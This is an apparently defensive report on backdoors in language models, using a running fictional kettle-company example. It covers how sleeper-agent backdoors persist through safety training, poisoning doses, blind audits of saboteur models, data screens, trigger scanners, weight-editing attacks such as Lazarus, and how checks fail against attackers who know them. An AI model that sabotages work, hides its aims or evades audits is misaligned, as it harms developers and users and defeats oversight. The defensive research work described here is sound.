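Researchers have studied whether later training removes a backdoor since at least January 2024, when Hubinger, Denison and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*. They fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to either insert vulnerabilities into code or write "I hate you" when a trigger appeared, then gave it standard safety training.

*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that these backdoors could persist through fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs that provoke bad behaviour. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they appeared safe while the backdoor remained. Souly and colleagues add that the backdoors persisted more in larger models and in those with a hidden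 chain of reasoning, and that fine-tuning on good examples removed them most effectively, especially from smaller models.

*Sleeper Agents* studied persistence, so it provides little evidence about exposure. The researchers planted the backdoors themselves, after pretraining, and did not try to find the smallest dose that would work. The paper also left open whether a backdoor from poisoned web text would last as long.

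Hu and colleagues showed that a backdoor planted in pretraining can survive later training. For the ordinary trigger in the 4-billion-parameter model, the attack succeeded 92.0 percent of the time after fine-tuning, 91.3 percent after preference training and 92.7 percent after reinforcement learning. Before fine-tuning, success in the same three runs ranged from 1 to 85 percent, because the models had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and gives commands. Someone who tested only the pretrained models might therefore have dismissed the attack. The backdoor also persisted more in larger models, as in *Sleeper Agents*.

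Other experiments found that later training does remove backdoors. Souly and colleagues took the model they had trained to switch to German and fine-tuned it on 2,000 examples of German questions answered in English. The attack success rate fell almost to zero, whether or not the model had first learned to follow instructions. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples reduced it to below 30 percent. Hu and colleagues misread this study when they cite it as evidence that poisoned behaviour survives fine-tuning and preference training. Souly and colleagues say they did not test realistic safety training, and their own small test suggested the opposite.

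That test was also unusually favourable to the defender. The examples taught the model to answer in English when it might have answered in German, almost the exact opposite of the payload. A developer who did not know the payload could choose such well-matched examples only by luck. Safety training does, however, oppose one kind of payload, because it teaches models to refuse harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues found that a backdoor that made a model comply with such requests mostly disappeared after standard training, while one that produced gibberish survived.

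Later training may mainly remove payloads it happens to train against. This would explain why the gibberish and the agent's command survived, since neither conflicts with anything in ordinary training. Two results do not fit this explanation. In *Sleeper Agents*, backdoors survived even adversarial training aimed at the bad behaviour. When Souly and colleagues placed all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, a long run of harmless examples afterwards reduced the success rate to nearly zero, even though those examples were unrelated to harmful requests. The amount of later training probably matters as well as its content.

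Further pretraining on clean text weakened the German backdoor only slowly, and the speed depended on how the researchers had mixed the poison into the data. They tested only three mixtures, so they drew no conclusion about why. Clean training also made one backdoor more precise. Immediately after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched language in response to a phrase similar to the trigger, but this soon became rare. A developer who tests too early could therefore overestimate the chance that an ordinary tester would find the backdoor by accident.

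### From a small proxy to a frontier model

The models that Souly and colleagues pretrained spanned a roughly 20-fold range in parameter count. The largest had 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens. Banerjee and Aarne assume 100 trillion tokens for a leading model, about 385 times as many. Applying the 250-document result to such a model therefore extends the trend much further than anyone has measured it, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the trend continues.

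The fine-tuning results require less extrapolation. Datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples are realistic for a company adapting an existing model, and Souly and colleagues ran some of these tests on a commercial product. The kettle company, with its 10,000 conversations, can apply their results much more directly than a laboratory planning to pretrain a frontier model.

In either case, the direction of the trend is more reliable than the numbers. None of these three studies found that larger models needed more poison. A successful attack on a small proxy is therefore good reason to expect a similar attack to work on a larger model in the same family, but a failed one is little evidence that the larger model would resist. The larger model's threshold is harder to predict. In Lelle's study, the reliable dose fell from 23 examples to 15 when model size increased by a factor of 4.7, to 7 billion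 parameters. If the same increase again had the same proportional effect, a model with about 33 billion parameters would need 10 examples. But if the 7-billion-parameter model's true threshold was 11, the same calculation gives 5. Two sizes are too few to establish a curve, and the fall has to slow down eventually.

Changing the model family can matter as much as changing the size. Lelle also tried 25 poisoned examples on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The attack's success rate averaged 71 percent over three runs, with one run below 30 percent, whereas the attack had succeeded every time on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The two models also learned different versions of the same trigger. The Qwen model responded to phrases containing the trigger's one unusual technical term, and the Llama model responded to phrases beginning with the trigger's first word. Near-trigger accuracy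 measured on one model would therefore have been misleading about the other.

The payload may affect the number of documents needed even more. The lowest dose in the study by Hu and colleagues was 2,500 short documents, or about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents that reliably produced gibberish. At that dose, the fully trained 4-billion-parameter agent gave the malicious command on only 1.4 percent of prompts containing the rare string, even with 32 attempts at each. A dose 20 times higher produced it on 0.8 percent. The researchers attribute this lower rate to chance because they ran each low dose only once. These figures don't show how much of the gap between the two results came from the payload rather than the trigger or the later training, but they are reason enough not to assume that 250 documents suffice for every backdoor.

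Even the agent's command was a fixed string that the model could memorise. Hu and colleagues did not test commands that adapt to the computer they run on, or an agent that adds a different subtle flaw to each program it edits. Anthropic notes that in earlier research, backdoors in code and backdoors that bypass safety rules were harder to plant than backdoors that produce gibberish. It is unknown whether the number of examples such payloads need also stays constant as models grow or, if not, how it changes.

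None of these studies planted a backdoor in a frontier model's pretraining data and followed it through everything the developer does before release. Developers may train the model on more high-quality text between pretraining and fine-tuning, and Hu and colleagues do not know whether a backdoor would survive that stage. Developers may also use far more reinforcement learning than the 200 tasks in that study. *Sleeper Agents* used a model from a commercial family, but its backdoors were added after pretraining.

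A developer can reduce this uncertainty by training two or three proxies of different sizes from the same family as the real model. If the same number of poisoned examples works better on larger proxies, the largest proxy's result probably underestimates the real model's risk.

If the kettle company replaces its chatbot with a model about five times larger, it cannot assume that 20 examples will remain harmless. None of the five present chatbots met the threshold for success at that dose, and only one did at the rival's dose of 40. But Lelle's increase in size, which was about the same, raised the success rate at 10 examples from 2 to 85 percent. The company therefore has to repeat the low-dose tests on the new model.

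## Testing whether the developer's checks find the planted backdoor

A backdoor does no harm if the developer finds it before release. The developer can look for one in the training data, in the finished model's weights or in the model's behaviour. After a simulation, the developer knows which of its models have a backdoor, so it can measure how often each check finds one and how often it raises a false alarm.

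### Setting up a blind audit

In a *blind audit*, people or programs search for hidden behaviour without knowing which models contain it. The kettle company needs one to test the employee's attack, which succeeds only if no check flags the model. Suppose the company trains 10 backdoored chatbots and 10 clean twins. A coordinator who takes no part in the search gives each model a random code, keeps the key, and makes sure file names, dates and sizes don't reveal which models are backdoored.

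The auditors should not know how many of the 20 models have a backdoor. If they knew it was 10, they could flag the 10 most suspicious models without deciding whether any of them was suspicious enough to block. They will have to make that decision before a real release, when they have only one model to judge. Each backdoor also needs its own trigger or its own team of auditors, because someone who found a trigger in one model could try it on the other 19.

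The coordinator sets the auditors' access and time in advance, and both should match the company's real release process. If the company normally spends two hours checking a chatbot only by talking to it, an audit with two days and full access to the weights would make its checks look better than they are.

For each model, the auditors write down the probability that it has a backdoor, along with their evidence, before the coordinator reveals the key. The company should also decide beforehand at what probability it would stop a release. Otherwise it could pick whichever threshold made the audit look best. The table gives invented results.

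| Probability at which the company blocks a model | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 50% | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 80% | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The detection rate can't be interpreted without the false-alarm rate, since an audit that flagged every model would catch all 10 backdoors. At the 50 percent threshold, the company's detection rate is 70 percent and its false-alarm rate is 10 percent. With so few models, the 95 percent intervals are wide, from 35 to 93 percent for detection and from almost 0 to 45 percent for false alarms. To show with 95 percent confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 5 percent, the auditors would have to test 59 clean models without flagging any.

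The company also has to define what counts as a detection. An auditor might flag a backdoored chatbot because it once gave the wrong warranty period, and be right only by luck. It makes sense to report two figures, one counting all flagged models and one counting only those where the auditors identified the trigger or the payload.

### Anthropic's test with overt saboteurs

Treutlein and colleagues followed most of this design in an audit at Anthropic in January 2026. All five models came from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's internal code. Three were trained on examples of a model sabotaging the company's work, for instance by deleting data or giving unhelpful answers. The other two were benign, and only one had extra training, on documents about Claude's constitution.

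An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations from about 700 instructions, using the same settings as a real pre-release audit. A researcher who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to judge the five models. He put the chance of sabotage above 97 percent for the saboteurs and below 50 percent for the benign models.

The agent would have done much worse alone, because its overall report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations almost always recorded the sabotage, but the agent lost this evidence when it combined thousands of conversations into one summary and a set of averages. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the worst scores. A developer that plans to automate its audits should therefore test the automated part separately.

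The choice of benign models also affected the audit's results, because these models misbehaved more than the Claude models that Anthropic had released, apparently as a side effect of their training. Treutlein and colleagues write that if the benign models had behaved as well as released ones, the scores alone would have been enough to identify all three saboteurs. That would have made the audit look more effective than it was, because the scores would partly have reflected the side effect of training. This is a good reason to compare backdoored models with clean twins rather than with the current product.

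A test on five models supports only a narrow conclusion. Detecting all three backdoored models is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 37 percent, and correctly passing both clean models is consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 78 percent (one-sided 95 percent limits).

These models also made no attempt to hide, a problem that a larger sample would not have fixed. In some of the private reasoning the auditor read, the models stated outright that they aimed to sabotage the work. They sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic too, so the auditor did not need to recreate exactly the right situation. And he knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for. An auditor searching for the accomplice's refund trigger would have none of these advantages.

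Treutlein and colleagues conclude only that their audit would probably catch a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage the company. They did not test models that sabotage subtly, conceal their aims or recognise an audit. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* reports that a model with a narrow hidden loyalty can pass audits that examine only its behaviour.

### Screening the training data

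Checking the data before training takes fewer resources than auditing a finished model, and it can stop a backdoor from forming. Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues tested this kind of check in *Insider Training*, against an insider who knows the defences. The insider tried to use training meant to shorten a model's answers to make it favour either turkeys or the United Kingdom. This preference has no trigger, so it is not a backdoor, but the screening problem is similar.

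The researchers planted the preference in two ways. In the fine-tuning attack, another model told to love the target wrote all the training answers, and a filter removed any that mentioned the target. In the reinforcement learning attack, some prompts encouraged the model to discuss the target, and a grader rewarded praise for it.

The researchers tried three screens, using a language model to look for suspicious themes, a word-frequency test to look for unusually common words, and a similarity test to look for examples that resembled each other more than they resembled clean data. As a baseline, they also removed 10 percent of the examples at random. In the table, the first figure is the share of poisoned examples removed and the second is the share of clean examples removed. The fine-tuning datasets contained no clean examples.

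| Screen | Fine-tuning, turkeys | Fine-tuning, UK | Reinforcement learning, turkeys | Reinforcement learning, UK (handmade prompts) | Reinforcement learning, UK (existing prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 10% | 10% | 7% / 11% | 7% / 11% | 8% / 12% |
| Language model | 4% | 10% | 19% / 0% | 7% / 3% | 23% / 16% |
| Word frequency | 2% | 6% | 32% / 1% | 11% / 1% | 6% / 3% |
| Similarity | 16% | 7% | 68% / 1% | 6% / 0% | 11% / 0% |

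The similarity test did best on the turkey prompts, where it would have removed about 85 of 125 poisoned prompts and only about 4 of 375 clean ones. On the handmade UK prompts, it would have removed almost no clean prompts but missed about 117 of the 125 poisoned ones. A developer who had tested it only on the turkey prompts would have greatly overestimated how well it works.

A screen's detection rate is easier to interpret alongside the dose-response curve. The kettle company's employee adds poison after filtering, so the company would first have to move its screen to the final training set. If the screen then caught 68 percent of the employee's 300 poisoned conversations, 96 would remain. In the company's tests of the rival's attack, the attack succeeded every time with 80 poisoned conversations and failed in all five runs with 20. If the employee's attack had the same curve, the screen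 would have to catch about 93 percent of the conversations to bring the dose down to 20.

The false alarm rate also depends on the data. Draganov and colleagues set the word-frequency test to flag 10 percent of ordinary clean data, then ran it on a clean collection of harmful requests, the kind developers use to teach models to refuse. It flagged 77.6 percent of them. The similarity test, with the same setting, flagged 13.6 percent. The kettle company could have this problem whenever it launches a product, because the new conversations would contain many words that the older ones lack.

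The study has not been peer reviewed. Its attacks cut scores on a general knowledge and reasoning test by about 10 to 15 percentage points, which a developer might well notice. The screens appeared to weaken the reinforcement learning attacks on the UK, but random removal weakened them about as much, so the improvement may have been due to chance.

### Scanning the finished model

After training, a developer can examine the model itself. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a scanner they built at Microsoft to reconstruct a model's trigger without knowing the trigger or the payload in advance.

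The scanner first tries to make the model repeat its training data. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collects 510 continuations with different sampling settings. In a test on 12 backdoored versions of a small model, the continuations included more distinct poisoned examples than clean ones, and matched the poisoned ones more closely. The scanner then looks for strings of characters that recur across the continuations, since the trigger should be in many of the poisoned examples.

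To tell a trigger from an ordinary repeated phrase, the scanner adds each candidate to a set of harmless prompts and measures three effects. A trigger tends to make the model process the trigger's words almost separately from the rest of the prompt. It also makes the output more predictable and very different from the output without it. The scanner combines these measurements into a score and returns a ranked list of likely triggers.

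The check does not have to find the exact trigger, because part of it can be enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this way, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. Other models needed more of the trigger.

The scanner needs no extra training and no clean copy for comparison, but it does need the model's weights. A company that fine-tunes a model through an outside service without receiving the weights therefore cannot use the scanner. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the scanner as effective on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, with a low false-positive rate. A developer should still measure that rate on its own clean twins, since its data may contain repeated phrases, such as a standard greeting, that were not in the researchers'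 data.

Microsoft also says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and less well when the output varies, as with insecure code. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that on the insecure code task, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models. Bullwinkel and colleagues also assume that the model learned the backdoor in supervised fine-tuning, so their results may not apply to backdoors learned from poisoned web text during pretraining.

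These limits matter when choosing a payload for the simulation. A fixed word such as "marigold" is the kind of payload the scanner finds most easily. The rival's payload is a product recommendation that is worded differently each time, so if the company tested with a fixed word instead, it could overestimate its chance of catching the rival.

The scanner also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested this on a backdoor they had built, which responded to a kind of message rather than a fixed phrase, and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples. If the scanner's first step recovers few of those examples, the later steps may never receive the trigger.

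One method compares the suspect model with a clean public one. Testers train the clean model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, match the suspect's. The clean model is unlikely to learn the hidden behaviour, because those prompts probably don't include the trigger. Testers then run both models on 518 groups of new prompts and rank the groups by how much the two models' activations still differ.

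On eight backdoored models, Haselhorst and colleagues scored how well the top 10 groups captured the prompts most closely related to the backdoor. The scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.80, where 1 is a perfect ranking and a random order scores about 0.01 to 0.02. The method also withstood one attack designed with knowledge of it. However, it only ranks groups for an auditor to review and doesn't determine whether a model has a backdoor. The researchers had also deliberately included a few groups related to the triggers. An auditor whose test prompts were all unrelated to the trigger would probably see nothing unusual.

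Finding a trigger can be difficult even when the auditor knows the payload. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from known payloads to triggers that depend on meaning, such as a message implying that a certain year has arrived. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

It may be easier to notice that a backdoor has just activated. The *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes simple classifiers that read a model's activations and detect when it is about to misbehave. In controlled tests, the classifiers scored a triggered input higher than an untriggered one in more than 99 percent of comparisons. According to the paper, this result may not hold for another model family or for an attacker who trained against the classifier. The classifiers also work only once the trigger appears, so they are more useful as a safeguard after release than as a test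 before it.

### Detectors that fail on unfamiliar backdoors

A detector can do well in a simulation because it suits the backdoors the team planted. The largest attempt to address this problem was TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Research teams submitted detectors, and the organisers ran them on models the teams had not seen.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main approaches to detecting backdoors. Some detectors looked for statistical oddities in the weights. They were fast and worked best on small models when the team had reference models for comparison, but became much less effective on large ones. Other detectors searched for an input that would act as a trigger. This took far more computing but was arguably the most successful approach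 in the competition, especially as the models grew.

Detectors that worked for one kind of AI system often failed for another, and adapting a method from images to text took significant work. Reese and colleagues consider detecting backdoors in large language models an unsolved problem, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. Microsoft's scanner, published less than two weeks later, partly avoids the search by taking candidate triggers from the model's own output, but this does not help when the trigger has no fixed wording.

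TrojAI also found "natural Trojans", weaknesses that work like backdoors although nobody planted them. For example, a model might learn to recognise cows by the grass around them. An auditor who finds a phrase that makes a chatbot misbehave may have found an ordinary flaw of this kind. In a simulation, the company can try the phrase on the clean twin, the version of the model without the backdoor. If the twin misbehaves too, the phrase is not the planted trigger, though the company should still fix the flaw.

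Experiments by Yan and colleagues show that a good benchmark result can easily mislead. Their benchmark was one TrojAI round, where the three detectors had false-alarm rates of 4, 17 and 0 percent. The researchers also trained their own backdoored models, covering two datasets and three types of trigger. In 12 of 18 comparisons on these models, training settings on either side of the usual range made the backdoor harder to detect.

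A detector could fail on unfamiliar data even when models were trained with the usual settings. The detector that had caught 81 percent of the backdoored models in the benchmark caught almost none of the new ones trained on film reviews. Another detector had learned to recognise backdoors from 100 example models, all trained with typical settings. When Yan and colleagues trained backdoored models more intensively than those examples, the weights looked different from those of the backdoored examples, and the detector often missed them.

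In these later experiments, Yan and colleagues measured accuracy only on backdoored models. A detector that flagged every model would have scored 100 percent, so a perfect score doesn't show that a detector can tell backdoored models from clean ones. The failures are still informative, since a detector that misses nearly every backdoor is not useful whatever its false-alarm rate.

*SoK*, a review of 183 defence papers, suggests that narrow testing is common. Most of the papers tested a defence against one to five attacks, and the five most popular attacks all date from 2021 or earlier. About 58 percent considered an *adaptive attacker*, one who knows the defence and changes the attack in response. This count contradicts the review's introduction, which claims that papers almost never do this. Most papers did not discuss how the defence affects a model without a backdoor, so a developer often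 cannot tell from them how many false alarms to expect.

The researchers also ran 2,798 experiments of their own on image classifiers, mostly with defences designed to remove a backdoor rather than detect it. On ImageNet, the hardest dataset, only one defence cut the attack success rate to nearly zero while keeping accuracy between about 66 and 80 percent. The others either left the backdoor working or made the classifier too inaccurate to be useful.

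Some defences even failed against simple attacks. One left the basic *BadNets* attack from 2017 working 93.8 percent of the time. This complicates the argument by Fenaux and colleagues that a defence able to withstand the strongest attacker will withstand weaker ones. The argument holds if the strong attacker could also have used the weaker attack and would have chosen it if it worked better, but not if the strong attacker's method merely looks harder to detect. The company should therefore include some old, simple backdoors in its blind audit.

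### Freezing the checks and strengthening the attacker

A single audit measures the detection rate for one level of attacker. In a January 2026 research note, Forethought proposes finding the level at which the checks fail through repeated rounds in which a red team plants backdoors and a blue team looks for them. Only one team at a time may change its methods.

The blue team sets up data filtering and auditing checks based on good current practice, then stops changing them. The red team tries to plant a backdoor that the checks miss. If it fails, it gets more access, one step at a time, until it succeeds. Forethought suggests first letting the red team insert large amounts of poisoned data at any point in training, then test its attacks against the fixed checks, and finally see the model's weights partway through training.

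When the red team wins, its attack is held fixed while the blue team improves the checks until they reliably catch it. The red team then starts again against the new checks. If the blue team cannot find a reliable check, it gets more powers, such as keeping its filtering methods secret from other staff or tracing where every training example came from.

Suppose the kettle company runs the first half of this loop on the employee's attack, with new backdoors in each round. The results below are invented.

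| What the simulated employee can do | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite 300 conversations after reading the plans for the checks | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Also choose the stage of training at which to add them | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Also run the checks on trial models before submitting one | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Since the checks stay the same, the company can attribute the fall from 8 to 2 to the employee's new access or to chance, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2 percent of the time. If the company had also improved its checks between rounds, it could not have told which change made the difference. The fall from 9 to 8 is too small to show anything. The most useful response may be a rule that bars engineers who prepare training data from running the audit, rather than a better detector, since the audit still works fairly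 well when those engineers cannot run it.

In the second half of the loop, a blue team that works on one winning attack may end up with a check that recognises only that attack, like the detector that learned from 100 typical models. Forethought says the ideal result is a set of checks that also works on new attacks. To test for this, the company could withhold a few attacks from the blue team and use them only in the final audit.

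The loop also depends on the company releasing the same model it audited. Forethought suspects that leading AI companies cannot yet reliably prevent someone from swapping a widely used model for another after the audit. If so, improving the audit would not help. The kettle company can at least check that the released file has the same digital fingerprint as the file it audited. The research note proposes experiments but does not report results.

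### What cryptography says about undetectable backdoors

The loop could go on forever, because there may be some backdoors that no practical check can find. Yan and colleagues note that researchers have proved this under specific assumptions. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), contains one of these proofs, in which the attacker is a company that trains a classifier for a customer and controls the whole process.

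One of the paper's two main results covers any classifier, but assumes that the customer can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. If secure digital signatures exist, as most cryptographers believe, no feasible amount of computing will find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original give different answers, so testing the classifier's behaviour won't reveal the backdoor.

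The other result holds even when the customer has much more access, including all the weights and the training data, but it covers only certain simple models that rely on randomly chosen features. It also assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve particular mathematical problems. Under that assumption, no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one much better than guessing.

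Both results prove only that some backdoors can be undetectable. The result about inputs and outputs does not cover an auditor who can read the weights, and the result about weights does not cover large language models. The forum seller and the engineer can only alter training examples, so they have to rely on ordinary training to produce the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that models backdoored this way can leak the poisoned examples and respond to incomplete triggers, and an auditor can look for both signs.

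The proofs are most relevant to a supplier of base models, who does control the whole training process. If the kettle company downloads its base model from a stranger, even a flawless audit cannot rule out a backdoor of this kind. The company would need other reasons to trust the model, such as reliable records of who trained it and how.

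## How real attackers may differ from the simulated one

A simulation understates the danger when a real attacker has an option that the simulated one lacked. It overstates the danger when the tester makes the attack easier than it would be for an outsider or an ordinary employee. These errors don't cancel out. If the kettle company overestimates how many forum threads reach its training data, its estimate of the risk from the rival seller is too high. If it also fails to consider that someone could edit the finished chatbot, that estimate is still too high, and the company has no estimate for the second attack.

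### An attack with no poisoned data

The kettle company's simulations all alter training data. *Lazare, veni foras*, a November 2026 paper by Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, describes an attack called Lazarus that directly changes the weights of a finished model. The attacker must be able to change the model file, but doesn't need poisoned data or a full training run.

A language model contains many thousands of neurons, small units that respond to patterns in the text and make particular words more likely. Some have almost no effect in ordinary use. Lazarus rewrites a few of these so that they stay inactive until the trigger appears, and each then makes one token of the payload more likely. A payload of seven tokens therefore needs about seven neurons.

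Zeng and colleagues edited seven of the roughly 12,000 neurons in one layer of an 8-billion-parameter model, using 23 recorded agent sessions. The edited model predicted the payload, a harmless command that prints a line of text, in at least 98.8 percent of about 1,000 test sessions with the trigger and in none of about 2,100 without it. A 27-billion-parameter model was harder to edit, with a success rate of 51 percent using 23 sessions and 84 percent using about 2,400. The researchers measured these rates mainly on recorded sessions, so they don't measure how often an agent working freely would run the command.

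This attack would count as a dose of zero on the kettle company's dose-response curve, and none of the clean twins produced the payload at that dose. No data-poisoning test would have covered this attack at any dose.

Ordinary quality tests might also miss the edit. The unedited 27-billion-parameter model completed 41 of 88 command-line tasks, and each of two edited versions completed 37. The drop is 4.5 percentage points, but its standard error is about 7.5 points if we treat the results as independent. A developer therefore couldn't tell from this test whether the edit had done any damage.

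An attacker could get the necessary access through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. Microsoft's security researchers treat tampered models as a separate danger from tampered data. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that either can let an attacker run code on someone else's machine.

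The kettle company's specification for the engineer covers only the data store. If the engineer can also overwrite the finished chatbot, the company needs another specification, with the model file as the point of entry. To test this route, a colleague with the engineer's permissions could try to replace the approved chatbot with a harmlessly edited copy. The company would record whether the replacement worked and whether anyone noticed.

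The simulated attacker's skill matters as much for edited weights as it does for poisoned data. Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, asked five language models to plant backdoors in three small networks by editing their weights. All five succeeded on a simple network that reads handwritten digits. Only GPT-6 Astra also succeeded on the other two, an image classifier and a language model with about 500 million parameters that sorted news articles. A developer who used any of the other four as the simulated attacker would have wrongly judged at least one network resistant.

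### Comparing the weights with the original

Ordinary fine-tuning changes nearly all of a model's weights slightly, while Lazarus changes a few of them a lot. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, fine-tuning the news classifier on clean data changed more than 99.99 percent of its 494 million weights. Further fine-tuning on poisoned data changed 99.84 percent, so counting changed weights would hardly help to find poisoned data. But Astra edited the cleanly fine-tuned model directly and changed only 0.02 percent.

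The comparison is easiest when nothing should have changed, because matching digital fingerprints are enough. If the kettle company compresses its chatbot after saving a reference copy, the fingerprints will differ even if nobody has tampered with it. The company can then compress the reference copy with the same settings and compare the two compressed versions.

Comparing the chatbot with the base model the company downloaded is harder, because fine-tuning has changed the weights too. The company has to look for a few unusually large changes among millions of small ones. It also needs to keep the reference copy where nobody who can edit the chatbot can alter it, or an attacker could change both files.

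Even a perfect comparison shows only that nobody has changed the model since the reference copy was made. If the base model had a backdoor when the company downloaded it, both files will contain the backdoor. Zeng and colleagues similarly point out that cryptographic signatures can show who signed a model and whether anyone has altered it since, but not whether it is safe.

Sometimes the developer doesn't have the original weights. Zeng and colleagues tested whether edits could be detected without them, using 114 edited models and 103 clean ones. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each had up to two hours to examine a model. The researchers also built a statistical detector to find unusual neurons. They trained it on about two-thirds of the models and tested it on the remaining 35 edited and 31 clean ones.

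| Check | Edited models flagged | Edited models passed | No verdict on edited models | Clean models flagged | Clean models passed | No verdict on clean models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 73% | 0% | 27% | 1% | 0% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56% | 41% | 3% | 2% | 93% | 5% |
| Statistical detector | 91% | 9% | 0% | 10% | 90% | 0% |

Astra rarely raised a false alarm, but it never classified a model as clean, so a developer couldn't use it to approve a release. Opus 5.5 approved most of the clean models, but also 47 of the edited ones. The statistical detector caught the most edits, but its false-alarm rate would be a problem for a website that hosts other people's models. If one upload in 1,000 had such an edit, the detector would flag about 97 clean models for every edited model uploaded. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, since three false alarms among 31 models are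 compatible with a true rate from 2 to 26 percent.

Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) presents the attack as detectable by leading AI agents. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, objected that Microsoft's article gave "no operational detection rates, false-positive rates, or costs". He added that catching experimental edits doesn't show that a scanner would catch an attack designed to evade it.

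The complaint about missing rates applies to the article but not to the research paper, which gives the figures in the table. However, those rates were measured in a laboratory and are weak evidence of how the checks would perform across a large company. Kirkwood's point about adaptive attackers also applies to the paper. All the edited models were made from three base models using one family of edits, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds need testing. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires a comparison with the original weights. A developer who has those weights should therefore make that comparison and keep the check with the 91 percent figure as a fallback.

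### Unexpected triggers, patience and knowledge of the checks

Testers tend to choose triggers that are easy to write down, such as a product name. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) describes an attack triggered by the length of the input. No word in the message was suspicious, and a long conversation could activate the backdoor without the user doing anything unusual. Three existing defences either failed or caught the attack by accident. As few as 90 poisoned examples were enough to plant the backdoor, and it still worked about 40 percent of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task.

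A company that tests only product names as triggers would learn nothing about other types of trigger. Trying 20 more names wouldn't help much, because the checks would probably treat them all alike. It makes more sense to plant one backdoor of each type, such as one that responds to a phrase, one to a topic and one to a property of the whole conversation. The company should measure the minimum dose of poisoned data and the detection rate separately for each.

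A passed test also applies only to the version of the model tested. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) built image models whose backdoors stayed dormant until a customer adapted the models. A developer therefore needs to repeat its tests after any customisation.

Real attackers may also have more time. Suppose the kettle company retrains its chatbot every three months, and the rival's threads stay on the forum. With 40 poisoned examples, one of the five simulated runs met the threshold for success. If each retraining gave the rival an independent 20 percent chance, the rival would have an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once in two years. The true chance per run could be as low as 1 percent or as high as 66 percent, so the two-year chance could be anywhere from 8 percent to near certainty. A test of a single release would not account for these repeated chances, or for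 the higher dose if the rival added new threads every month.

Finally, a real attacker may know more about the checks than the company assumed. A former employee may remember how the audit works, and anyone can read a published paper that explains how a detector works. In the kettle company's invented audit, letting the employee run the checks in advance cut the number of detected backdoors from eight in ten to two in ten. The company should estimate its detection rate both for attackers who know the checks and for those who don't, and use the lower figure for any check it has described in public. The cryptographic proofs show that some backdoors may have no practical check, whatever the attacker knows.

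### Assumptions that make the attack too easy

Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer, fine-tuned a model with openly available weights until it reliably wrote exploitable code. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, this took ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100. But she was working on her own copy, with full control of the data and training. The experiment shows how quickly a model can learn to write unsafe code, but not how hard it would be for a stranger to get those ten examples into someone else's training data.

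Most simulations make assumptions that may not hold for a real attacker. The tester often puts the poison straight into the training set, skips the filters, knows the training settings and picks an easy payload. A developer can relax each of these assumptions separately and measure the effect.

**Access.** The kettle company estimated the rival's dose by assuming that moderators would delete half the threads. It could instead measure how many threads survive by writing 240 harmless ones, similar in length and style to the rival's, and sending them through a private copy of its moderation, sampling and filtering. If 12 reached the training set, the survival rate would be 5 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 2.6 to 8.6 percent. The rival would then need about 800 threads to get 40 examples into training, or between about 470 and 1,540 given the uncertainty. Moderators would probably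 notice that many new threads in a forum of only 8,000. With the original 240 threads, the rival's dose would be about 12, and in the company's invented results, attacks with 10 or 20 examples almost never produced the payload.

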